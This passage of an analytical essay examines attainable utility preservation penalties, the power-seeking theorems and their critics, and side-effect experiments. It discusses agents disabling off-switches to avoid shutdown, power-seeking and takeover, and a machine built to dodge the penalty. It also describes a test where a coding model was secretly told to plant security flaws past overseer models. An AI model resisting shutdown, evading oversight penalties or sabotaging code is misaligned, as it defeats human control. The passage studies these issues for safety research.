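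### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner proposed the conjecture without a proof, but he cited his own theorems on power as support. He and his co-authors had released the first of them in 2019 and later extended them. The theorems concern how often power-seeking is the best policy, and they are the most rigorous evidence available on part of the conjecture.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) base their central argument in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* on counting reward functions, and illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man. In a simplified version, the player can die at once to a ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest value in two of them and a fruit does in the other four, so twice as many of these reward functions favour staying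 alive as favour dying.

Turner and colleagues extend this to agents that collect reward over time in an environment with finitely many states. Suppose one action leads to a set of possible futures, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first with the states relabelled. If the agent can't reach either set of states in any other way, the action with more futures is optimal for at least as many relabelled versions of any reward function as the other action is. In these models, being switched off is usually a dead end with only one future, so most reward functions make it optimal for the agent to avoid it.

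The original theorems concern optimal policies, which real training rarely produces. Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has $n$ distinct variants that lead to the larger one, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

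Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change in the reward can redirect it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore explores far better and can learn to reach many different combinations of items, depending on the reward. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

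They also say their results don't prove that people will build unaligned agents that seek power over the world. The results aren't concerning if the agent is aligned, and they don't apply if its decision procedure can't be redirected. They are less worrying if changing the settings affects only the agent's immediate actions and not the final outcome.

A larger gap is that the theorems' models contain a single agent, and no quantity in them represents what anyone else can achieve. Turner and colleagues separately conjecture that agents which care almost as much about the distant future as the present tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that they offer no extended argument for this conjecture. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could leave an agent with fewer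 options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with.

The own-reward penalty also relies on the claim that catastrophes come from power-seeking, so an agent that stops seeking power is safe. The theorems don't establish this, because they concern only how many goals make power-seeking optimal. Even a proof that every unaligned goal favours power wouldn't show what the agent does once the penalty has made seeking power suboptimal. The agent could still cause Krakovna's accidents without seeking power.

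Thorstad questions the counting argument itself with a thought experiment that replaces the single switched-off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being switched off. In the second case, the number of states is not good evidence about what agents will do.

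This weakens the theorems as predictions about an arbitrary agent, but it matters less to a designer who already knows $R$. For a particular $R$, the claim that power would help rests on ordinary reasoning about the task, and that reasoning is often good. For example, without counting relabelled rewards, a designer can see that an agent rewarded for paperclips could use more steel.

Thorstad also objects that an agent may limit how far it goes to get something useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent that maximizes an incomplete $R$ lacks such concerns unless the designer wrote them into $R$, so the comparison is least reassuring for the agents that Turner had in mind. Thorstad doubts that advanced systems would be given their goals so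 crudely. If he is right, the conjecture applies to fewer real systems, and designers need the penalty less.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, a more favourable conclusion than Thorstad's. He uses decision trees instead of the reinforcement-learning models, so the agent may rank final outcomes in any order. But without information about an agent's goals, it is often impossible to say which of two options gives it more power, because one may be better for some goals and the other for different ones. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well in that position as in any other, whatever it wanted.

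The theory therefore best supports the conjecture for agents capable of taking over the world, which is the case where Turner most needed support. It offers much less guidance on smaller gains, such as a second factory or a larger budget, which a penalty on individual actions has to assess. Equation 5 can always compare these gains, because $V^*_R$ assigns a number to every state, but it ranks them by how much they help with $R$. A laboratory that the agent can't use to make paperclips doesn't increase $V^*_R$, even if the agent could use it to threaten a city.

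## Can an agent do useful work under this penalty?

Equation 5 rewards an agent for collecting $R$ and penalizes it for becoming better placed to collect $R$. Krakovna argued that the task and the penalty therefore directly oppose each other. If $\lambda$ is low, the agent just optimizes $R$, and if it is high, the agent does nothing. There may be no value of $\lambda$ that produces what the designer wanted, an agent that does the task with restraint. Krakovna credited the point to Shah, who had argued it in words and in algebra.

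Shah said he didn't know what it would mean to optimize for something without becoming more able to optimize for it. Optimizing for paperclips means acting over some period so that there are more paperclips, while becoming more able to make them means acting now so that later actions will produce more. He thought the two differ only in actions that pay off immediately. The closest interpretation of Turner's instruction he could find was therefore "be greedy", which would stop an agent from doing almost anything that takes preparation.

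### Shah's calculation

Shah's algebra starts with a simplified penalty. The reward depends only on the state, the no-op freezes the whole environment, and a fixed number replaces the denominator. Moving from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ then costs $c\,[V^*_R(s_{t+1})-V^*_R(s_t)]$ for some constant $c$. Over a whole plan, most of these differences cancel:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t c\,\big[V^*_R(s_{t+1})-V^*_R(s_t)\big]=-c\,V^*_R(s_0)+c(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}V^*_R(s_t).$$

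The term $-c\,V^*_R(s_0)$ is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the agent's decisions. The rest is a penalty of $c(1-\gamma)V^*_R(s)$ for every step the agent spends in a state $s$. With $c=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the penalty is 1 per step in a state with value 10 and 10 per step in a state with value 100. Shah concluded that the penalty keeps the agent away from good states in proportion to how good they are according to $R$. If the formula omits losses, as equation 5 does, the equivalence is exact only for plans on which $V^*_R$ never falls.

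He then turned to equation 5 with its real denominator, again in a deterministic world where reward depends only on the state. Write $s_*$ for the state that follows the best action for $R$. Acting and idling earn the same immediate reward $R(s)$, which cancels:

$$V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)=\gamma\big[V^*_R(s_*)-V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\big].$$

For the best action, the numerator of equation 5 is the expression in brackets, so the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$. In the corridor, only unrewarded steps cost this much. Under Shah's assumptions, every step of the best plan does, as long as idling would be worse. If the task never ends, an agent that follows the best plan for $R$ gets

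$$V^*_R(s_0)-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma(1-\gamma)},$$

which is $V^*_R(s_0)-11.1\lambda$ when $\gamma=0.9$. The deduction doesn't depend on what the plan is. If taking over a country is worth more $R$ than sweeping a floor, a designer who raises $\lambda$ will therefore stop the floor-sweeping agent first.

The same algebra, taken a little further than Shah's argument, shows where the all-or-nothing behaviour comes from. Suppose some other action $a$ achieves a fraction $f$ of the best action's advantage over idling. Its penalty is $\lambda f/\gamma$. If $A$ is the disadvantage of inaction, the action improves the agent's prospects for $R$ by $fA$, so the net gain is

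$$f\left(A-\frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\right).$$

If $A$ exceeds $\lambda/\gamma$, the agent should choose the largest possible $f$, which means the best action for $R$, and otherwise it should choose $f = 0$. An action with half the benefit also incurs half the penalty, so it never beats both extremes. This calculation covers only one step and leaves out later penalties, so it doesn't give the right threshold for $\lambda$ in a longer task.

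To take a middle course, the agent would need actions that earn some reward while leaving $V^*_R$ no higher than idling would.

### An agent that foresees its own success

Shah also doubted that a perfectly informed agent can gain power in Turner's sense. In a deterministic world, such an agent's estimate of its prospects already accounts for its whole plan, so it never has reason to revise that estimate.

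Turner agreed, and extended the point to worlds with chance events. Suppose an agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Its prospects are 5 before the toss and either 10 or 0 afterwards, so the average change is zero. An agent with correct beliefs can't expect its own prospects to improve. Turner wrote that an agent that appears to gain power had, in a sense, always had it, and people only later realize this. The argument made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formula for "don't gain power". Shah suggested looking at worlds with several agents, where no agent can be larger than its environment, so none can predict it perfectly.

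Shah thought equation 5 amounted to telling an agent to optimize $R$ but not long-term $R$, which he found strange. He compared it to two older ways of making an agent try less hard.

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected reward reaches a threshold, instead of looking for the best one. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over ordinary actions, such as the ones a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction of them, ranked by expected reward. Suppose an action drawn from the starting distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of being catastrophic. A quantilizer that draws from the top 1% then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking a catastrophic action, even if all of the catastrophic actions rank in the top 1%.

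Shah said he would rather use either of these methods than equation 5, since they are simpler and easier to understand. Neither method measures power. In the Pac-Man example above, suppose a satisficer chooses at random among the outcomes worth at least 3. It always survives in the two assignments where death is worth 0, and survives half the time in the other four. It never favours dying, so overall its choices still lean towards staying alive.

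### How much penalty a task can bear

The corridor makes the objection concrete. With $\gamma=0.9$ and the reward three moves away, walking to the end is worth 0.81. After the penalties on the first two moves, the return is

$$0.81-2.11\lambda.$$

If $\lambda$ is below about 0.38, the agent takes the same walk as an agent with no penalty. Otherwise, it stands still.

The limit depends heavily on the length of the corridor. From ten moves away, the reward is worth 0.387 and nine moves carry a penalty, so the limit falls to about 0.057. At $\lambda=0.1$, the agent would take the short walk but not the long one, although both give it the same power.

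Whether the agent can do useful work also depends on how finely the programmer divides time. Suppose the three-move corridor stays the same length, but the agent makes ten small decisions for each one it made before. The programmer raises the discount factor per decision to about 0.99 so that the reward loses value at the same rate as before.

| Walk | Return | Agent walks if $\lambda$ is below |
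|---|---:|---:|
| 3 moves | $0.81-2.11\lambda$ | 0.38 |
| 10 moves | $0.39-6.81\lambda$ | 0.057 |
| 3 moves, each split into 10 | $0.74-25.4\lambda$ | 0.029 |

Splitting the moves cuts the limit to about a thirteenth of its earlier value, because equation 5 penalizes each decision by nearly the same amount, however little it achieves. A designer could compensate by lowering $\lambda$, but would then be adjusting it for the number of decisions in a task, when it was meant to express how badly the reward might be misspecified.

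The limit on $\lambda$ rises in proportion to the reward. If the reward at the end of the three-move corridor were 10 instead of 1, the agent would walk to it for any $\lambda$ below 3.84. This complicates Turner's plan to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it, because among tasks of equal length, the agent first becomes willing to do the one with the most $R$ at stake.

### A small reward beside a large one

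A corridor with only one reward can't test whether the agent would settle for a smaller one. Suppose instead that there is a reward of 1 three moves to the left and a reward of 10 three moves to the right, and that collecting either ends the episode.

If the agent can retrace its steps, going left incurs no penalty. At the start, $V^*_R$ is 8.1, because the agent could go right. It falls to 7.29 after one step left, when the large reward is four moves away, and to 6.56 after another. The agent is getting closer to the small reward, but the large one still determines $V^*_R$, and equation 5 doesn't penalize losses. The left route is therefore worth 0.81 whatever the value of $\lambda$. The right route is worth $8.1-2.11\lambda$, so the agent switches to the left once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.45.

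This is a middle course. A designer who starts with a high $\lambda$ and then lowers it sees the agent do the small task first and can stop there.

Now suppose a door locks behind the agent after its first step to the left. That step lowers $V^*_R$ from 8.1 to 0.9, still without a penalty, but the small reward is now the best one available. The next step towards it raises $V^*_R$ from 0.9 to 1 and incurs a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, or $\lambda$ after discounting, so the left route is worth $0.81-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is high enough to make the right route worse than the left, neither is worth taking, so the agent goes right until $\lambda$ reaches about 3.84 and takes neither route above that.

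The agent also won't take the middle course if both routes begin with the same steps. Suppose it must walk two cells to a fork, with the small reward one move away on one side and the large reward one move away on the other. Both routes then incur a penalty of $2.11\lambda$, so the agent never has a reason to choose the small reward.

| Layout | Small reward | Large reward | As $\lambda$ rises, the agent |
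|---|---:|---:|---|
| Agent can retrace its steps | $0.81$ | $8.1-2.11\lambda$ | switches to the small reward at 3.45 |
| Door locks after one step left | $0.81-\lambda$ | $8.1-2.11\lambda$ | stops at 3.84 |
| Routes share two steps | $0.81-2.11\lambda$ | $8.1-2.11\lambda$ | stops at 3.84 |

So the all-or-nothing objection holds in two of these layouts and fails in the third. Oddly, in the layout where it fails, the agent does the modest task freely only while it can still reach the large reward. If a cautious designer walled off the right-hand side to remove the dangerous option, only the small reward would be left, and the agent would ignore it unless $\lambda$ was below 0.38. At $\lambda=4$, the agent would therefore stop doing the useful work.

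Krakovna proposed a test with a similar structure. The environment would allow three behaviours: putting a strawberry on a plate without taking over the world, putting it there while taking over the world, and doing nothing. An agent with the own-reward penalty would pass if it placed the strawberry without taking over the world. It would fail if changing $\lambda$ only switched it between taking over the world and doing nothing. She wanted the test to leave out subagents, the helper programs an agent might build to get around its penalty, because she believed Armstrong was already working on environments for those.

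The three layouts suggest that the result would depend on how the programmer built the environment. Equation 5 can hold if placing the strawberry leads away from the takeover and the agent could still turn back, but it fails if the two plans share their early steps. Real plans often share them, since an agent would have to learn how its surroundings work before it could carry out either plan.

### Making paperclips without a bigger factory

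Turner thought the instruction made sense, even if his formulas were flawed. He asked Shah to imagine managing a factory whose owner wants as many paperclips as possible this month, but will fire Shah if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah could still plan ahead and prevent problems rather than act greedily, but he would have to work with the capacity he started with.

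Shah replied that he could follow this order only because Turner had named two forbidden things he already understood. Even then, he didn't know where the limits were. He asked whether he could repair a broken machine, buy another factory, or make the workers stay longer. He also asked whether it would count as an upgrade to find steel that produced fewer defective clips, or to use propaganda to get other people to hand over their clips, and what it would mean to cure cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner called these good questions and said he still had an intuition that the idea had merit.

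Equation 5 gives answers, but they don't match the owner's order. If a machine will fail unless someone oils it, oiling it leaves the agent with a higher $V^*_R$ than a no-op would. Equation 5 therefore penalizes the agent for preventing a problem, even though the owner explicitly allowed that. It also penalizes learning. Krakovna observed that an agent rewarded for designing new viruses would be penalized for reading biology textbooks. If reading is the best next step and earns no immediate reward, the penalty is the full $\lambda/\gamma$, whether the book is about bending wire or taking over steelworks.

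In 2021 Turner explained what he had wanted by comparing it to hiking. A hiker who starts at 1,050 feet may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet, which allows a long walk but not climbing a mountain. Equation 5 has no such range. It compares each step with standing still, penalizes every step up, and doesn't offset that penalty when the hiker steps down. A hiker who crossed three low hills would be penalized for each climb, even without leaving the permitted range.

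### Work that pays at once

Some useful work avoids the penalty. Equation 5 ignores immediate reward, so an agent can keep collecting it as long as doing so leaves the agent no better able to earn future reward than idling would. One of Turner's readers pointed out that the agent might then repeat a small rewarding action forever and pass up a better project that takes several steps, even one that needs few resources.

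Suppose a button gives a reward of 1 each time the agent presses it. The agent could instead work on a project that gives a reward of 4 on every third step and 0 on the others. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no penalty, pressing the button forever has a discounted return of 10, and repeating the project has a return of about 12. The penalty for the two unrewarded steps in each round of the project totals $2.11\lambda$, while pressing the button incurs no penalty. For any $\lambda$ above about 0.25, the agent therefore presses the button instead of working on the project.

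Here too the agent neither stops nor fully optimizes $R$. Whether this is good for the designer depends on what the button does. If it makes one paperclip from the wire on the table, the agent is doing modest, useful work. If it strips the wiring from the building to make paperclips, the agent incurs no penalty for that either. Hubinger identified this weakness.

A designer could try to make longer tasks worthwhile for the agent despite the penalty by rewarding intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. Another reader worried that such an agent would only do what a person had already recognized as useful. It might never invent a new paperclip machine, because nobody would know to reward it for making the parts. Turner answered that an optimal agent still considers later rewards, so it can take unrewarded steps when the later reward is large enough. That is true under equation 5,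 but the later reward must also outweigh the penalties for all the steps.

Shaping can also remove the penalty entirely. The following calculation, which nobody in this debate offered, uses the three-move corridor again. The designer removes the reward for reaching the end and instead subtracts reward for delay: 0.081 for each idle step at the start, 0.09 one cell later, 0.1 beside the goal, and more for walking backwards. Every plan now earns exactly 0.81 less than before, so without a side-effect penalty the agent would rank its plans in the same order as before.

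But $V^*_R$ is now 0 in every cell, because the agent can always walk straight to the end without a fine. Moving forward no longer raises $V^*_R$, so the penalty is 0 at every step and the agent walks to the end for any value of $\lambda$. If reaching the end gives the agent control of a town's steel, that isn't penalized either. The two versions of $R$ describe the same task and give the agent the same abilities, so the difference in penalty must come from when the reward arrives.

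### Penalizing average gains instead

In January 2021, the reader who had asked about the paperclip machine put a simpler case to Turner. An agent can't make a paperclip in one step. It can only start moving its arm towards the wire, and equation 5 seems to penalize it for that. Turner agreed that the agent might be penalized heavily here and said this was one reason he wasn't satisfied with the equation. In the same exchange, he favoured penalizing average gains across many goals.

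A small example supports his change of mind. An agent stands midway between two goals, each three moves away, and $R$ rewards it for reaching the right-hand one. It can step right, or use that move to pick up a bicycle that puts both goals two moves away. Either choice raises $V^*_R$ from 0.81 to 0.9, so Equation 5 penalizes them equally, even though only the bicycle increases the agent's general ability to reach goals.

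Averaging over both goals distinguishes a step to the right from the bicycle. The step raises the agent's prospects for the right-hand goal by 0.09 and lowers them for the left-hand goal by 0.081, for an average gain of 0.0045. The bicycle raises both by 0.09, so its average gain is twenty times as large. If the designer counted the loss as zero, the step would score 0.045, still only half as much as the bicycle. The agent can therefore walk to its goal with little penalty and has a reason to leave the bicycle alone.

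Going back to many goals also brings back the loophole that led Turner to use $R$. He had imagined a capable agent building a machine that steps in whenever the agent pursues one of the auxiliary goals, so that the agent's prospects for those goals never rise. In the bicycle example, the machine would lock the wheels whenever the agent headed left. If the right-hand goal wasn't among the auxiliary goals, the agent could take the bicycle, ride to the right, and incur no penalty.

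## What the experiments tested and found

Most experiments on AUP used auxiliary rewards unrelated to the task, so they mainly test the sampled-goals penalty. Turner also tried the primary reward as the auxiliary reward in SafeLife and in a gridworld with an off-switch, and reported both results briefly.

### Five small gridworlds

The levels in *Conservative Agency* are so small that a table can hold every value the agent learns. Turner and colleagues chose each level to test for a different mistake. In Options, the shortest path to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck. In Damage, the shortest path runs into a person pacing back and forth. In Correction, the agent shuts down after two steps, too soon to reach the goal, unless it disables its off-switch.

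The other two levels test for bad incentives that a penalty can create. In Offset, the agent earns its reward by pushing a vase off a conveyor belt, and it should not put the vase back afterwards. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave the pallet alone.

For each trial, the researchers drew new auxiliary rewards at random, 30 by default. The agent acted randomly for 4,000 episodes, then trained for another 2,000 while mostly following the penalized reward, with $\gamma=0.996$ and $\lambda=0.67$. This agent compared each action with a single no-op. The researchers also built agents that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level, and changed one design choice at a time to see which mistakes came back.

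| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, planning ahead | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, one-step comparison | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
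| AUP, penalty on losses only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

An agent passes the Correction test if it accepts shutdown without reaching the goal. The agent disables the switch when the penalty counts only losses, blocks the pallet when the baseline is the starting state, and puts the vase back when the baseline is inaction. These results match the predictions from the earlier arguments about gains and baselines.

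The one-step comparison fails Correction because the agent can still disable the switch after a single no-op, and most auxiliary rewards favour doing so. Disabling the switch and idling therefore give almost the same attainable utility. If the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on, the researchers calculate that disabling the switch changes attainable utility by only 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give a change of 250. The planning agent simulates several more no-ops after each choice, so its comparison includes the idle agent's shutdown.

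These results support the stepwise baseline and the penalty on gains more than they support random auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five levels too if it used the same baseline and also penalized gains. They varied the number of random rewards but did not compare these rewards with the primary reward or with a model of what people want.

The experiments also varied $\lambda$ and the discount factor. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never ended an episode by reaching the goal. In Options, side effects returned when $\lambda$ was small. With a low discount factor, ordinary movement incurred a large penalty because the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings.

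Five random rewards were enough in these experiments. With fewer rewards, performance fell most in Options, the environment with the most states, so Turner wrote in *Attainable Utility Preservation* that serious environments might need exponentially more rewards.

### The off-switch test of equation 5

In 2020, Turner tried equation 5 in the Correction level, with the reward for reaching the goal as the only auxiliary reward. The ordinary AUP agent with a one-step comparison disabled the off-switch whenever $\lambda$ was at most 1, while the agent using equation 5 did so only when $\lambda$ was at most 0.125. A designer lowering $\lambda$ from a high value could therefore reach a value one-eighth as large before the agent started to resist shutdown.

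However, neither threshold shows that the penalty is specific to the switch. Turner explained that the ordinary agent's only substantial penalty, about $\lambda$, comes from ending the episode at the goal, so the agent stops trying to reach the goal once $\lambda$ exceeds the reward of 1.

Under equation 5, the agent is penalized for following the best route to the goal but not for reaching it. As in the corridor, each unrewarded step on that route adds a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, whether the agent is disabling a switch or crossing an empty floor. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the penalty for eight such steps is about $8\lambda$, which exceeds the reward of 1 once $\lambda$ is above 0.125. Turner didn't attribute his threshold to the length of the route, but a route with eight unrewarded steps would produce almost exactly that threshold. If that is the cause, an agent with the same distance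 to walk and no off-switch would give up at the same $\lambda$.

The planning agent with random auxiliary rewards gives better evidence of a penalty for avoiding shutdown. At $\lambda=0.67$, it left the switch alone, while the one-step agent disabled it. The main difference between them was whether the comparison extended far enough ahead to include the shutdown.

In Correction, an agent that refuses to disable the switch also gives up the task. A fairer test of equation 5 would give the agent another way to do useful work, as Krakovna's three-outcome test does.

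### One learned auxiliary reward in SafeLife

SafeLife levels are much larger, with billions of states, and their patterns can keep changing long after the agent disturbs them. A random reward for every state would be impractical to learn, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary reward from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an observation and then tries to reconstruct it. Their autoencoder compressed each view of the level into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward and was not chosen to represent anything people value.

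The agent first took 100,000 random steps, which provided the images for training the autoencoder. For the next million steps, the researchers trained a second network to estimate how much auxiliary reward the agent could obtain after each action. They then froze this network and trained the agent for 3.9 million steps on the primary reward minus the AUP penalty. This version of the penalty has no denominator, and $\lambda$ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

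In the three "append" tasks, the agent earned reward for making gray cells in marked areas. Append-still had more fragile green cells than append-still-easy, while append-spawn added sources that created yellow cells at random. In prune-still-easy, the agent earned reward for removing red cells. None of these rewards depended on the green cells, so the researchers used a hidden measure of side effects based on how far the final green patterns differed from those that would have developed without the agent. A perfect score was 0, and disturbing one pattern typically added 4.

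The researchers mainly compared AUP with the same learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trained without a penalty. They also trained DQN without a penalty, and a PPO agent that lost reward for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives AUP's results relative to ordinary PPO, then compares the state-change penalty with AUP.

| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | State-change penalty compared with AUP |
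|---|---|---:|---|
| Append-still-easy | Higher | 27.8% | Less reward, also few side effects |
| Append-still | Lower | 63% | Less reward, fewer side effects |
| Append-spawn | 11% higher | 39% | Usually no reward |
| Prune-still-easy | About equal | About 75% | Less reward, far fewer side effects |

DQN eventually earned more reward than AUP on append-still-easy and append-still but did very badly on append-spawn. AUP's episodes on append-still averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO.

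The simple state-change penalty did well on side effects in the three tasks without random spawners. Little changes in those tasks unless the agent changes it, so a penalty on any change closely matches the hidden score. In append-spawn, cells also change on their own, and the penalized agent wandered without completing its task. Unlike the state-change penalty, AUP reduced side effects and still earned a competitive reward across all four tasks.

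The size of the reduction is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers generally used four sets of eight levels per task and five training runs per set, and results varied considerably between sets. In a separate test on append-still-easy, AUP's side effects with its default settings were just over half of PPO's, rather than 27.8%. A reviewer of the paper by Turner and colleagues also noted large overlaps between the main results.

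### Findings that Turner and colleagues could not explain

The most surprising result was that one auxiliary reward worked so well in SafeLife, where four or eight performed worse, even though more random rewards had reduced side effects in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspected that goals are correlated strongly enough that any one of them is enough to detect a destroyed pattern. This could explain why one reward is enough, but not why adding more made the agent perform worse.

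In the compression experiments, describing each observation with more numbers usually increased side effects, even though it gave the auxiliary reward more information. The auxiliary values became harder to learn, which may be why. A reviewer pointed out that this makes it impossible to separate the effect of a richer description from that of poor learning.

The researchers also tried replacing the autoencoder with a random weighting of the pixels in a shrunken image. This barely helped in most tasks, but on append-spawn it earned as much reward as the autoencoder version and removed 48% of PPO's side effects. They didn't know why AUP did better in append-spawn, which has random changes, than in prune-still-easy, which seems easier.

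AUP also learned faster than PPO once training on the penalized reward began. The researchers suggested the penalty might act as reward shaping, even though its auxiliary reward contained no information about the task. If so, some of AUP's success could come from easier learning rather than from protecting the agent's other options.

### The primary reward as the auxiliary reward in SafeLife

A reviewer asked whether the primary reward would work as the auxiliary reward. Turner and his co-authors tried it, and the agent earned about as much reward as ordinary PPO and caused about as many side effects. They explained that changes in the agent's attainable primary reward did not correlate with side effects.

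This is direct evidence for Krakovna's prediction that the own-reward penalty would do badly in SafeLife, although the researchers gave no detailed figures. The primary reward doesn't depend on the green cells, just as it didn't depend on the vase in the earlier examples. A random reward based on the whole observation can depend on the green cells without being designed to protect them.

The test replaced the auxiliary reward in ordinary AUP with the agent's primary reward, so it didn't test the later changes in equation 5. Those changes would not make the penalty sensitive to green cells that have no effect on the task. Turner considers SafeLife the wrong setting for his argument about power, so the result doesn't show whether the own-reward penalty could restrain an agent that competes with people.

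### Learned policies and optimal policies

Attainable utility formulas assume that the agent knows the most reward it could obtain after each action. For the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues proved that the values the agent learns approach the correct ones if it keeps exploring every possibility and its learning rate decreases at a suitable rate, but the neural networks used in SafeLife have no such guarantee.

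Small errors matter because AUP subtracts two estimates that are often nearly equal. Suppose the agent could obtain 100 units of auxiliary reward after either an action or a no-op. If the network estimates 101 for the action and 99 for the no-op, the difference is 2 when it should be 0, and training on this penalty would discourage a harmless action.

Equation 5 is even more sensitive, because it also divides by a small difference. In the corridor with the reward three moves away, $V^*_R$ is 0.81 and the disadvantage of inaction is 0.081. An error of 0.04 in that disadvantage is only 5% of $V^*_R$, but it changes the penalty for a step forward from $1.11\lambda$ to about $0.74\lambda$ or $2.2\lambda$, depending on the direction of the error. With a discount factor closer to 1, the disadvantage is an even smaller fraction of $V^*_R$. Turner and colleagues suggested learning the difference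 from inaction directly instead of estimating two large values and subtracting them.

In a 2021 addition to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner warned that an agent's learned estimates of its own prospects may not change when it affects something far away. He expected AUP to work better for a robot handling nearby objects.

Training can also conflict with Turner's plan to lower $\lambda$ from a high value, because an agent that faces a large penalty too early may learn to do nothing before it learns the task. For this reason, the SafeLife researchers instead raised $\lambda$ gradually, so that the agent could learn to earn reward first and then reduce its side effects. When they tried final values above 0.5, the agent eventually stopped moving.

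This schedule leaves the agent free to cause damage while it learns. That is acceptable in a simulated game, but a designer who needs to prevent a catastrophe can't first train the agent to carry out the dangerous plan and then penalize it. The guarantee that slowly lowering $\lambda$ will produce a reasonable plan before a catastrophic one also assumes that the agent finds the best plan at each setting. A learning algorithm may miss the reasonable plan at one setting and find a catastrophic one at the next.

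On SafeLife's append-spawn task, AUP earned 11% more of the primary reward than PPO. An optimal policy for that reward would have earned at least as much as AUP, so PPO's policy was not optimal. A penalty can therefore improve a poor learner's performance even if it would reduce a perfect learner's.

An online introduction to the SafeLife work by Turner and colleagues now includes Turner's warning that reward shapes an agent during training but doesn't specify its goal. An agent rewarded for avoiding side effects may learn a habit that avoids them during training without acquiring the goal of preserving the auxiliary reward it can attain.

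Predictions about new situations depend on which view is correct, though the measured reductions in side effects do not. The main SafeLife comparison used the same levels for training and testing. Other tests used more training levels, including some in which every episode had a new level. Side effects generally increased with the number of levels, but even AUP's worst settings caused fewer than PPO. This suggests that the learned behaviour carried over to some new levels, although all the levels came from the same generator.

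Turner's warning applies less to the gridworld agents that planned ahead, because they explicitly searched for actions with high penalized reward. It matters more for his argument that $V^*_R$ limits what an agent can obtain under $R_{\text{AUP}}$. That inequality describes the best possible policies for two reward functions. It doesn't limit a trained agent's ability to get something else it has learned to pursue.

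### Newer systems replace attainable utility with other scores

Researchers who study language-model agents often measure side effects without training the agents to avoid them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points to tests that use simulated tools to expose risky actions, and to software that blocks dangerous tool calls while the agent runs. AUP has also influenced methods that change how an agent chooses its actions.

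*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) estimates its auxiliary values from imagined situations rather than from the agent's current task. Like AUP, it compares each action with a single no-op, but its penalty is meant to apply only to negative effects.

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati move further from the original formula in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. A main AI model proposes actions and rates their usefulness, while other models, called overseers, score the same actions. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious baseline:

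$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i |q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

Here $q_i$ is an overseer's score and $a_0$ is the baseline action. The scores don't have to measure what anyone can achieve in the future. The system chooses the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda\Delta$, so it applies the penalty directly to each decision and doesn't rely on training the main model to account for it.

It also adjusts $\lambda$ after seeing whether the chosen action caused harm:

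$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

The observed loss $\ell_t$ is between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.3$, a harmful action raises $\lambda$ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel the increase from one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate near 5%.

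Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 software problems from SWE-bench. A coding model wrote three solutions to each problem with different amounts of effort, and the least thorough solution served as the baseline. For about half the problems, the researchers secretly told the model to put a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten overseers, all calls to a weaker model, reviewed the solutions.

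| Choice of solution | Flawed solutions accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always least thorough | 0% | 12.0% |
| Penalty, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Penalty, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Penalty, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

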